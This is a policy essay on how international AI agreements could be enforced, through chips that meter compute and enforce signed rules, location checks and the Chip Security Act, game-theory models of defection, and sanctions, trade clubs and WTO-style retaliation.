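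To enforce a compute threshold, each guarantee processor counts the operations that went into a result. When the result moves to another chip, a signed receipt travels with it, and the next processor adds its own count. If a partly trained model arrives with receipts for 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and the next stage would take it past a threshold of 10²⁵, the processor blocks that stage. Other rules could require a model to pass safety tests during training, or forbid the chip from sending a powerful model to any device without a guarantee processor.

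If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. Its makers could also design it to destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses, but then a false alarm would ruin an honest owner's chip.

The processor can enforce only rules that a program can check from the computation, and a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor.

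A rule of this kind normally applies to every chip, so it can prevent violations but can't punish a particular violator. An operating licence can do that, because its issuer can refuse a particular owner. Petrie and colleagues would allow both on the same device, for example by requiring a licence only for very large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a stricter version in which a verifier must approve each computing job before the chip will run it. It estimates that development would take two to five years and warns that the verifier might need substantial access to the developer's algorithms, which privacy-preserving verification is supposed to avoid.

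### How far away is this?

Ansari's ratings for enforcement by hardware are mostly low.

| Mechanism | Rating by Ansari, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licences for large training runs, enforced by the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Limits on networking built into the chip | Speculative |

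If leading chipmakers had begun in late 2026, the development and deployment times Ansari cites would put enough of the new chips in use between mid-2032 and late 2034. The plans also depend on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced chips, because a country with its own factories could build chips without the restrictions. Ansari expects the few companies' dominance to shrink over a similar period.

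Ansari found no prototype of multiparty control, in which a training run starts only once several parties have signed to authorize it. Nobody has settled how the parties would manage the keys, who would choose the signatories, or what should happen when one of them doesn't respond. An engineer could build and test a security block in a laboratory, but these questions are partly political, and the answers determine whom the system can punish.

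### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that governments could base on flexHEG devices. In a verification-based agreement, the hardware reports compliance but does not block violations. If a state breaks the rules or stops reporting, the others have to respond by other means, and would probably stop complying. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block computations that break jointly approved rules, and a government needs other governments' signatures to change those rules.

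A ruleset enforced by the chips is harder to abandon suddenly than a verification-based agreement. A state that makes its own chips could still leave by producing unrestricted ones, but this would take time, giving other states a chance to react. Under a verification-based agreement, every state keeps a large stock of chips that can already do forbidden work, so the race would restart the same day the agreement collapsed.

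Verification alone gives governments no new power to coerce anyone, because the owner of a chip knows what proof is being requested and can refuse an unlawful demand. A ruleset enforced by the chip gives some of that power to whoever signs the rules. The rules also have to define dangerous computations precisely, for a technology that its own developers don't fully understand. Aarne and Petrie doubt that chips could check every rule by themselves and suggest a combination in which chips would block the clearest dangers and report on the rest.

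Petrie and colleagues describe a middle course called binding commitments. Each state locks its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed period and can't undo the lock early, and other states can verify that the lock is in place. If states promise to renew their locks well before they expire, a missed renewal serves as a warning. This would make promises more credible without requiring any outsider to hold a key to the state's chips, but outsiders couldn't use the lock to punish a violator.

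### Five governments with one key each

Suppose five governments hold one key each, and every chip accepts new rules signed by enough of them. If all five must sign a new restriction, any one can block it, including the government whose conduct made it necessary. If three signatures are enough, three governments can restrict the other two, even if those two have done nothing wrong. For example, the three could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival.

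If k of n holders must sign, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block a decision. Refusals protect the accused when the decision is whether to impose a new restriction, but punish it when the decision is whether to renew a licence. The table shows what would happen if licences expired after three months and a violator held one of the five keys and always signed for its own chips.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop its chips | Allies it needs to keep running |
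|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | None |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |

If one signature is enough, nobody can punish a key holder, because it can renew its own licences. If all five must sign, a single holdout can stop every chip in the scheme within three months and could demand concessions for its signature. Thresholds in between avoid both problems, but any group of governments large enough to stop a cheat could also stop a rival that had kept every rule. If three signatures are required, for example, three governments could do either by refusing to sign.

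Aarne and Petrie propose that every approver must sign any change to the rules. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs. Each version of the rules would expire after about three months, but if the approvers couldn't agree on a new version, a majority of them, or even just one, could extend the current one. For operating licences, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so nobody's chips would be disabled unless all of those states refused to sign.

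A key holder's power to block enforcement protects against abuse, but it also protects a violator that holds a key or has an ally that does. Russia's vetoes in the UN Security Council similarly protected Syria, which had no veto of its own.

Barring an accused government from signing for its own chips has the same effect as requiring one more signature, because the accused would always sign for itself. Requiring two signatures from the other four governments, for example, is the same as requiring three from all five. The smallest useful change is to require two signatures instead of one, so that a violator needs at least one ally. That might be enough against an isolated state, but the United States and China would each probably find another government to sign.

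Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto, because a majority could otherwise force a leading AI developer to share its technology. They think a state might accept majority decisions if it were sufficiently unsure whether it would end up in the minority. But the United States and China can already guess that they would be the main targets of those decisions.

A low threshold for extensions also makes cheating easier. Five governments could sign a stricter rule, and one could then secretly extend the old version in some of its own data centres. The chips there would be unable to detect that a newer rule existed. Other states could require every chip to report which version it was running, but the cheat could claim that any missing chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signing key inside a sealed device that numbers everything it signs, so that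 a government couldn't approve two conflicting versions unnoticed. They leave the details to further research.

### Fallback rules for small computations

Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline ruleset to limit the damage from a deadlock. A chip would fall back on these simple rules when its current rules or licence expired. Small clusters with slow connections to the outside could still run anything. Larger ones could still run computations that an authority had irrevocably approved, such as using a finished model known to be safe. They compare this to a bill of rights, because no later signature could revoke it.

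The baseline would also make a penalty easier to impose. If refusing a licence stopped only large training runs, businesses and hospitals could keep using the violator's existing models, so other governments would lose less by punishing the violator.

It is difficult to stop owners from combining small clusters into one large training run. If the baseline allowed clusters of 100 chips, an owner of 100,000 chips could run 1,000 clusters at once, and only the slow connections between them would prevent one large run. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and one project whose machines exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. These models were well behind the leading ones, but the methods are improving. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, so a limit that was safe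 when the chip was made could be too high a few years later.

A tighter baseline would leave less room for this, but it would also give key holders more power over ordinary users. Early flexHEG devices might have no baseline, because Aarne and Petrie expect one to be very hard to build into the first versions.

### One state escapes while the others remain bound

The most serious danger in a ruleset-based agreement is that one state learns to unlock its chips while other states' chips still obey the rules. Physical attacks would probably give the others some warning, because even a state with advanced laboratories would have to alter its chips one by one. But a firmware flaw could let it unlock a large fleet very quickly. Ansari considers a back door inserted during design or manufacturing the more serious threat from states, because it could affect an entire production run.

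In the example with five keys, suppose the first government finds such a flaw. Its chips can now train any model and may still report full compliance. If the other four governments discover this and want to lift the restriction on their own chips, the first government can refuse under a unanimity rule. If renewals also need all five signatures, it can withhold its signature until the other four governments' licences expire. The enforcement system would then disable the chips of the governments that obeyed the rules, while the first government's chips kept running.

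Allowing a single signature to renew would prevent the shutdown, but if one of the five governments cheated, the other four would still be bound by the old rules unless they could lift a restriction without its signature. Requiring only four signatures to loosen a rule would let them do so. Four governments could then also drop a restriction merely because they found it inconvenient, but a rule that four of the five no longer wanted would probably not last anyway.

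Aarne and Petrie think many important states could find ruleset-based agreements unacceptable, because one state might escape the rules on its chips while the others remained bound. A verification-based agreement limits the cheat's head start, because the others can resume forbidden work as soon as they detect the violation. Whether that threat is enough to keep states in the agreement depends on what they expect to gain by leaving. Chips that enforce the rules themselves constrain a violator more tightly, but they also do more harm if the violator gets around them.

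### China's questions to Nvidia

The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 showed how a government might react to foreign control over its chips. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to sell in China under American export controls. In July the US government agreed to let sales resume after banning them for some months. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 had such functions.

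On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips had kill switches or back doors and wrote that they should not have them. He argued that a built-in shutdown function would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying so, and China was trying to reduce its dependence on American chips. Both arguments still apply to the designs described above. Petrie's blocks would be harder to exploit than a simple remote command because they store no secret on the chip for a hacker to steal. But a stolen signing key would still be disastrous, and a quorum would not reassure a buyer whose government held none of the keys.

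Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote shutdown for this reason, and points out that the IAEA has no power to switch off a nuclear plant remotely. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares shared control over chips to distributing a veto. Holding one of the keys might satisfy China, but it would also let China block action against itself.

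### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The United States has moved towards chips that report their location. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting its signing key. Ansari rates the software version of this check as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

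*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that location checks would let honest owners prove that they had not diverted their chips, which could reduce the burden of complying with export controls. The checks become a means of enforcement if a chip stops working when it can't confirm that it is in a permitted region.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His bill would have required security mechanisms in advanced AI chips before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, supporters said the bill would make the Commerce Department implement location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지'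 의무화* (2026) notes that the text did not require location tracking or remote shutdown.

The committee's version gave the department a year to require a mechanism that could reliably show whether a chip had been illegally diverted. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled audit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and Shavit's sampling scheme relies on random inspection for similar reasons.

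The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

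By early December 2026, the leaders of both chambers and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

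That same week, without waiting for the vote, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for American government audits. In 2025 Nvidia had defended optional software under the user's control, but this software is no longer optional for those customers. Eastland describes it as a tracking tool, not an off-switch. It is also far from a shared verification system, because the audits are for the US government alone and the requirement doesn't cover neoclouds inside the United States.

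## Can states punish a violator together without a central authority?

Under a verification-based agreement, chips report violations and governments have to respond to them. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a world authority that could punish it, so any joint penalty would depend on governments choosing to impose it. But a government bears the cost of its own sanctions, while every party to the agreement benefits from them.

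Suppose ten states are considering sanctions against a violator. Each state that joins loses 4 in trade, but it also helps discourage the next violation, which is worth 1 to each of the ten states, including itself. If all ten join, each ends up with 10 − 4 = 6, but a state that stays out while the other nine join gets 9. Staying out is better by 3 whatever the others do, so no state joins and they all get nothing. Each state receives only a tenth of the benefit it creates, whereas the single inspector in the inspection game received all of it, and a benefit of 10 would easily have justified a loss of 4.

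People sometimes punish others at their own expense. In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported that students in a Zurich experiment paid to fine group members who contributed little to a common fund, even though they would never play with the same people again. They also reported that contributions rose. Governments may be less willing to punish, because exporters and voters complain about the cost of sanctions. A state with enough at stake may still act alone, but the penalty then depends on that state's interests.

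### Punishing those who fail to punish

One remedy is to penalise bystanders too, which the American political scientist Robert Axelrod tested in a computer simulation in 1986. Each of 20 players could cheat to gain 3 points, and every other player then lost 1. A player who noticed the cheating could punish it, which took 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. Successful strategies spread to the next generation. Without a penalty for bystanders, players who left punishment to others did better than those who punished, and after 100 generations only one of five runs had even a partial norm against cheating.

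Axelrod then let players also punish anyone who had noticed someone cheating and done nothing, with the same point losses for punisher and punished. All five runs now produced a strong norm against cheating. With these losses, a witness does better by punishing the cheat if the chance of being punished for doing nothing is above 2/9, or about 22%.

The simulation assumed that players who punish cheats are equally ready to punish bystanders. Without that assumption, players would leave punishing bystanders to others, just as they did with punishing cheats, because it also reduces the punisher's payoff by 2. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo reprogrammed the model in 2005 and found that some modest changes to the settings made the norm collapse.

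The United States already does something similar. It fines foreign banks that move dollars for sanctioned countries, and the French bank BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for doing so. A single government can enforce these sanctions because so much of the world's trade needs dollars. The practice also provokes resistance, and since 1996 the European Union has forbidden European companies to obey some American sanctions. In an AI agreement, the other parties might be able to bear cutting off one country that kept selling chips to a violator. If half the parties kept selling, punishing them would hurt the rest more than punishing the violator would.

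### Withdrawal from the agreement as the penalty

The other parties could instead stop complying themselves. This avoids much of the free-rider problem, because a state that resumes training protects its own position whether or not others do the same.

Iklé's objection was that measures which merely restore the earlier balance leave a violator with little to lose. That is true if the violator doesn't mind losing the agreement. But if governments signed it to avoid a disaster, its collapse hurts the violator as well. Aarne and Petrie built a simple model of two rival states to estimate when that loss is large enough to deter cheating. It uses four quantities:

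- U(C), the value to a state of continued cooperation, set to 1
- U(W), the value of winning an AI race, relative to cooperation
- P(doom), the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides
- P(W|D), the chance that the first state to defect wins the race that follows.

Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. The first defector can therefore expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and the agreement is stable when

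U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1, the limit on P(W|D) is 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74. A state would need odds of almost three to one to gain from cheating. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56, which is slightly better than even odds.

| Value of winning | Limit on the defector's chance of winning, if P(doom) is 0.1 | The same limit, if P(doom) is 0.3 | P(doom) above which cheating never pays |
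|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.90 |

The last column follows from the fact that no chance of winning can exceed 1. If cheating doesn't pay even for a state that is certain to win, it never pays. Setting P(W|D) to 1 gives U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, and so

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

Aarne and Petrie print P(doom) > 1/U(W) instead, which doesn't follow from their own stability condition. The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. The printed threshold falls as winning becomes more valuable, so the mistake makes agreements look safest when the prize is largest. When winning is worth 4, an agreement would be stable under the printed formula at any risk above 25%. But at a 25% risk, a state with an even chance of winning could expect 4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.5 from cheating, 50% more than from cooperating.

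The choice of U(W) matters most. A state that is content with its current position would put it near 1, while one that values every additional territory or resource equally would put it between 2 and 10. Aarne and Petrie choose 1.5 as a reasonable middle. They set P(doom) at 10%, drawing on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, and assuming that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race. The 10% figure is defensible, but a government's decision depends on what its leaders believe, which a survey of researchers does not measure.

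### How fast detection helps, and when withdrawal backfires

If the verifier detects a violation quickly, the other state can start racing almost as early as the violator did, which keeps the violator's chance of winning, P(W|D), close to 0.5. Slow detection lets the violator build a lead. In this model, a better check therefore deters violations even without a fine or an embargo. This is one of the better arguments for cryptographic verification between states, though it is weaker for hidden clusters, which the cryptographic check doesn't cover.

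Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds the cost of monitoring and the passage of time. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each state, an undetected breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A state caught cheating in time ends up in the open race, so the required chance of detection q satisfies 3.2 − 2.2q = 2.5, which gives about 32%. This low chance is enough to deter cheating because the race is so much worse than the agreement. The arrangement would still be uncomfortable, since a state that cheated would have a 68% chance of getting away with it.

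The injured state must also be willing to carry out its threat after it discovers a breakout. In Gan's model, that state gets 1.0 if it restarts its own development and 0.6 if it waits, so it restarts. If it feared the race more than falling behind, it would wait, and its rival could count on that.

The agreement also becomes harder to enforce over time. Both states keep buying chips during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. In the example, the weaker state is six months behind. It would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader if it started cheating immediately, but only 5.7 months if it started two years into the pause. Monitoring has to become more intensive to catch it in time, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. If a response takes two months to organise, this happens after only 10.9 months. The IAEA's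 Board took longer than the 12 months available at the start of this example just to report its 2025 finding on Iran to the Security Council. The example's values are all illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the most important ones.

Withdrawal is a crude penalty because most failed proofs are false alarms when violations are rare. A state that withdrew over a single failure would probably bring down the agreement and start a race by mistake. The danger of collapse might itself hold an agreement together, as Aarne and Petrie note, because a collapse would raise the probability of an AI catastrophe, but this helps only until somebody makes a mistake.

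A proposal from October 2026 would slow the restart. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, more than two dozen researchers suggested that for perhaps ten years chipmakers produce only "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but not train new ones. A state that withdrew would then have fewer training chips to race with. But an honest state that had let its training chips wear out would also struggle to answer a rival that had hidden some, so its threat to withdraw would deter less.

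### What the two-state model leaves out

Most governments would rather lose an AI race than suffer a nuclear war, but both outcomes have a value of 0 in the model. If losing is worth 0.5 instead, with winning at 1.5 and the risk at 0.1, the limit on P(W|D) drops from 0.74 to 0.61. Aarne and Petrie accept that this would make cheating somewhat more tempting.

The two states may also start from unequal positions. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from a race, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. It would join if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at above 17%, or if the weaker state offered concessions worth at least 0.08. Such concessions are also a form of enforcement, because the leader could lose them by cheating later.

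Each side needs to trust the other even when both would gain most from cooperating. The model describes a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best if both cooperate but worst if it cooperates alone. Each will therefore race if it expects the other to race. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. US Vice President JD Vance gave the same reason for not promising a pause, saying in an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that he didn't know whether the United States would stop, because China might not.

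When an agreement has more than two members, withdrawing from it punishes compliant states along with the violator. If one of 30 members cheats and the rest resume training in response, they punish each other as much as they punish the cheat. If the violator is minor, the other members would probably keep the agreement and look for a penalty that falls on the violator alone.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

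Scott Barrett, an economist who studied environmental treaties, argued that they work when their terms make it worthwhile to join and comply. The penalty must also be one that the other members would carry out.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, comes close to collective punishment without a central authority. It barred members from trading those chemicals, and products containing them, with non-members. Enforcing the ban cost members little because it also stopped their competitors from moving production abroad. Each new member made it more expensive to stay outside, and nearly every country joined.

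Under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. But it could avoid this by refusing a new target or leaving the protocol. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty.

In Barrett's models, when cooperation brings large gains, the remaining members would give up a great deal by abandoning it to punish one defector. They carry on without the defector, and other countries see that it went unpunished. Broad agreements therefore tend to hold where they add little to what countries would have done anyway. The Montreal Protocol was an exception, helped by affordable substitutes for the banned chemicals, but a government that wants the world's most capable AI model has no obvious substitute for it.

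### Trade clubs and certified countries

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries willing to cut emissions form a "climate club" and put a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. In his simulations, no sizeable coalition survived without a penalty, but small tariffs were enough to hold a large one together. Tariffs also give members a reason to punish, since they bring in revenue and protect domestic firms. The simulated club worked best when it required only moderate cuts, because a high carbon price made membership cost more than the tariff.

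AI could have the same problem on a larger scale. In the two-state model, with a prize worth 2, a 10% risk of catastrophe and a 70% chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.26. The trade penalty would therefore have to reduce the violator's payoff by more than 0.26 on average, over a quarter of what it expects from cooperation. If other governments had only a 30% chance of carrying out the penalty, it would have to reduce the payoff by 0.87, and few embargoes do that much damage to a large economy.

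*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a club of states for civilian AI. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, that meet international oversight standards. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Each government would regulate its own developers, which is easier than having foreign inspectors do it, and other governments would enforce the standard at their own borders.

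GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* names the international aviation and maritime organizations as models. In aviation, the UN agency sets the safety standards and each state decides whose airlines to admit. The United States, for example, checks whether foreign aviation authorities meet the standards. It downgraded Mexico's rating in 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States for more than two years. American airlines kept flying to Mexico, so the downgrade did little harm to the United States.

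A ban on goods that "embody" AI would be harder to apply, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a forbidden model to design a car part. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered restricting goods made with the banned chemicals but not containing them, and decided that this wasn't practical. Members could target AI services, robots or advanced chips more easily, but this would leave much of the violator's trade unaffected. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which has this narrower focus because it builds on existing chip export controls.

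A penalty on a whole country also falls on companies that obeyed the rules. This may be useful, because it gives those companies a reason to press their government to act against the company that broke the rules.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests giving a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. Such a network could decide quickly, but if the host government refused to enforce the pause, the other members would have to fall back on sanctions or withdrawal.

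The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, gives some idea of how effective certification can be. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks worldwide then treat those countries as riskier. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that a listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, the group only suspended Russia's membership and rejected Ukraine's requests to blacklist it. Poorer countries with fewer allies have been less able to avoid being listed.

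### Retaliation with a tribunal's permission

The World Trade Organization (WTO) separates judging a violation from punishing it. A panel decides whether a government has broken the trade rules. If that government doesn't comply in time, the injured state may ask permission to raise tariffs on its goods or suspend other obligations to it. The members grant permission unless all of them, including the injured state, agree to refuse. The violator therefore can't veto the penalty, much as no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the return of UN sanctions on Iran under snapback.

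In 1999 the WTO let the United States retaliate against $191 million of European trade a year over Europe's rules on banana imports, and the two sides settled in 2001. Antigua, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against the United States over online gambling, and in 2007 the WTO let it suspend $21 million a year in American intellectual property rights. Antigua did not do so in the years that followed, because a fight could hurt it far more than it hurt the United States.

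Permission to retaliate doesn't give weak states the power to punish strong ones. In 2002, Mexico proposed letting World Trade Organization members sell their right to retaliate to another member that could use it. This would have given states not harmed by a violation a reason to help punish it, but the members did not adopt the proposal.

WTO retaliation cannot exceed the harm from the continuing violation, and it normally doesn't cover harm done before the deadline for compliance. A violator can therefore break a rule for several years, stop just before the deadline and face no retaliation. This would be much too lenient for an AI agreement, because a developer needs to break the rule only once to have the model. Arbitrators would also have trouble putting a monetary value on the harm from a secret training run, whereas they can estimate lost sales in a trade dispute.

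A leading power can disable a tribunal, as the United States did by blocking new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which lost its quorum in December 2019. A losing government could then delay retaliation indefinitely by appealing to a body that could not meet.

Even so, a ruling before the penalty would be valuable between nuclear powers, because it would show the accused state and everyone else that the penalty was a limited response to a violation and not the start of a wider conflict.

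### Do governments need help or threats?

In the 1990s, the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that punishment is the wrong starting point. They said that governments obey most treaties most of the time, because they negotiated the terms themselves and because changing policy again takes effort. They attributed violations mainly to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time that reforms take. They considered sanctions expensive, rare and often unfair, and thought treaty bodies should rely on reporting, technical help and persuasion. Scholars call this the managerial view.

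George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that the good record of compliance is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments tend to sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Few need a threat to obey such treaties. They call a treaty "deep" to the extent that it changes what states would otherwise do. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, and the larger the penalty must be to deter cheating. Managers of shallow treaties may see no need for enforcement because nobody has tried to agree on anything that would require it.

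The chemical weapons record supports both helping states comply and punishing violators. Legal help and patience gradually brought late declarations from governments with no reason to hide anything, but did not stop Assad's attacks. An AI agreement would also need both approaches. When a proof fails because of a software bug, the operator needs engineers and a deadline. A state that has hidden 10,000 chips doesn't need technical help to comply, so other states would have to punish it.

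If the United States and China reported AI incidents to each other faithfully for five years, that would be a welcome early success. But it would be weak evidence that they would obey a limit on training, because a government that obeyed the limit could lose the lead in AI, which is more serious than the embarrassment it might suffer from reporting an incident.

Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) presents mutual restraint as the rational choice for each state. That is right in a stag hunt, provided each state trusts the other to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so neither would choose restraint without monitoring and a credible response to cheating, even though both would gain from it. Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, so the disagreement is partly about how much governments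 want to win.

A day later, on 18 November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. These can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, because a state gains less from cheating once the other side can see it and respond. A model of this kind therefore still needs one of the penalties above.

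### Evidence that every government can check

Joint sanctions can fail because governments don't all believe the same thing at the same time. If sanctions need eight of ten states, and each has an independent 70% chance of finding the evidence convincing, the chance that at least eight are convinced is only 38%. A proof that every government could check for itself might convince all ten at once. Each would also know that the others had seen the same result, which helps a government that is willing to act but afraid of acting alone.

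But it doesn't make any state more willing to bear the cost of sanctions. If all ten states were certain of the violation but each still had a 70% chance of joining, the sanctions would fail just as often.

The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a good test because no government could seriously doubt that Russian troops had crossed the border. On 2 March 2022, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore the invasion, but only about 40 imposed sanctions. India, which abstained, raised Russia's share of its oil imports from about 2% to more than a third, buying at a discount. The sanctions were still a large joint penalty against a permanent member of the Security Council, imposed without orders from a central authority. They came mostly from American allies who felt threatened themselves. The sanctions reduced Russia's revenue and access to technology but did not end the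 war.

Every state could check some of the evidence in an AI case, but not all of it. Any number of governments could check a zero-knowledge proof without seeing the model. But in Shavit's design, the recomputation runs on a small trusted cluster, so states that did not help to build or inspect the cluster would have to trust its result. Evidence of an undeclared run would often be secret.

The simplest fact to make public is that a proof is missing. An agreement could require each operator to publish a valid proof by a fixed date, and every government would then see at the same time if one was missing. Governments wouldn't know why it was missing, so the same kind of inquiry that follows a failed proof would still have to come before any penalty.

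Public evidence would also make it harder for governments to hide why they stay out of sanctions. A government can claim to doubt an ambiguous finding, but when its own experts can check the proof, it has to admit that it is protecting its trade. This makes Axelrod's second kind of punishment a little more practical, though some government must still be willing to carry it out.

### When the violator is the United States or China

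Trade exclusion works best against a country that needs the club more than the club needs it, and neither leading AI power is in that position. In April 2025, the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods to well over 100%. China also restricted exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and electronics firms need. Within about five weeks, both governments agreed to cut the new tariffs sharply. Although the dispute was over trade rather than a broken treaty, it gives some idea of how long either country could keep up an economic penalty against the other.

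Other countries control parts of the chip supply chain that both the United States and China need. The only maker of the most advanced lithography machines is in the Netherlands, and factories in Taiwan produce most leading AI chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in principle punish either power, but they would find it very hard to act against the United States, because Taiwan depends on American military support and the Netherlands is an American ally. They might well join the United States in acting against China, as they have over export controls.

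Each leading power could still punish the other by withdrawing from the agreement and resuming AI training, but a Chinese threat to do so would worry American leaders less than an American threat would worry China's. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. China might therefore have to rely on other pressure, such as restricting rare earth exports.

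American leaders may see little point in joining for the same reason. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* observes that a state that expects a lasting and decisive advantage from its lead has no incentive to accept even mutual monitoring. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would not accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place. They want Washington to seek a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's AI progress. That could persuade China to negotiate, but the United States would have to stop throttling once a deal was in force, or China would have nothing left to lose by breaking it.

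It is also doubtful whether either government would keep its word. A former American arms control official says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. Chinese officials can point out that the United States left the Iran agreement while Iran was still complying.

A limited response might keep one violation from ending the whole agreement. If inspectors found an undeclared run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the agreement could let the injured power carry out one run of the same size and require the violator to accept extra inspections for a year. The injured power could act alone and at once, and both powers would keep the limits on larger runs. But a smaller response also gives the violator less to lose. If the violator loses only its lead and keeps the rest of the agreement,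 it is back in the position Iklé described. The real penalty would have to come from the extra inspections or from a deposit that the violator forfeits.

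## Can states enforce an agreement one by one, through sabotage or force?

A government that can't persuade others to join sanctions could try to stop a forbidden training run by itself, by sabotaging the project or destroying the data centre. It would judge the evidence, choose the penalty and carry it out alone, so no other government could veto the penalty, and it could act while the run was still going on.

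### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

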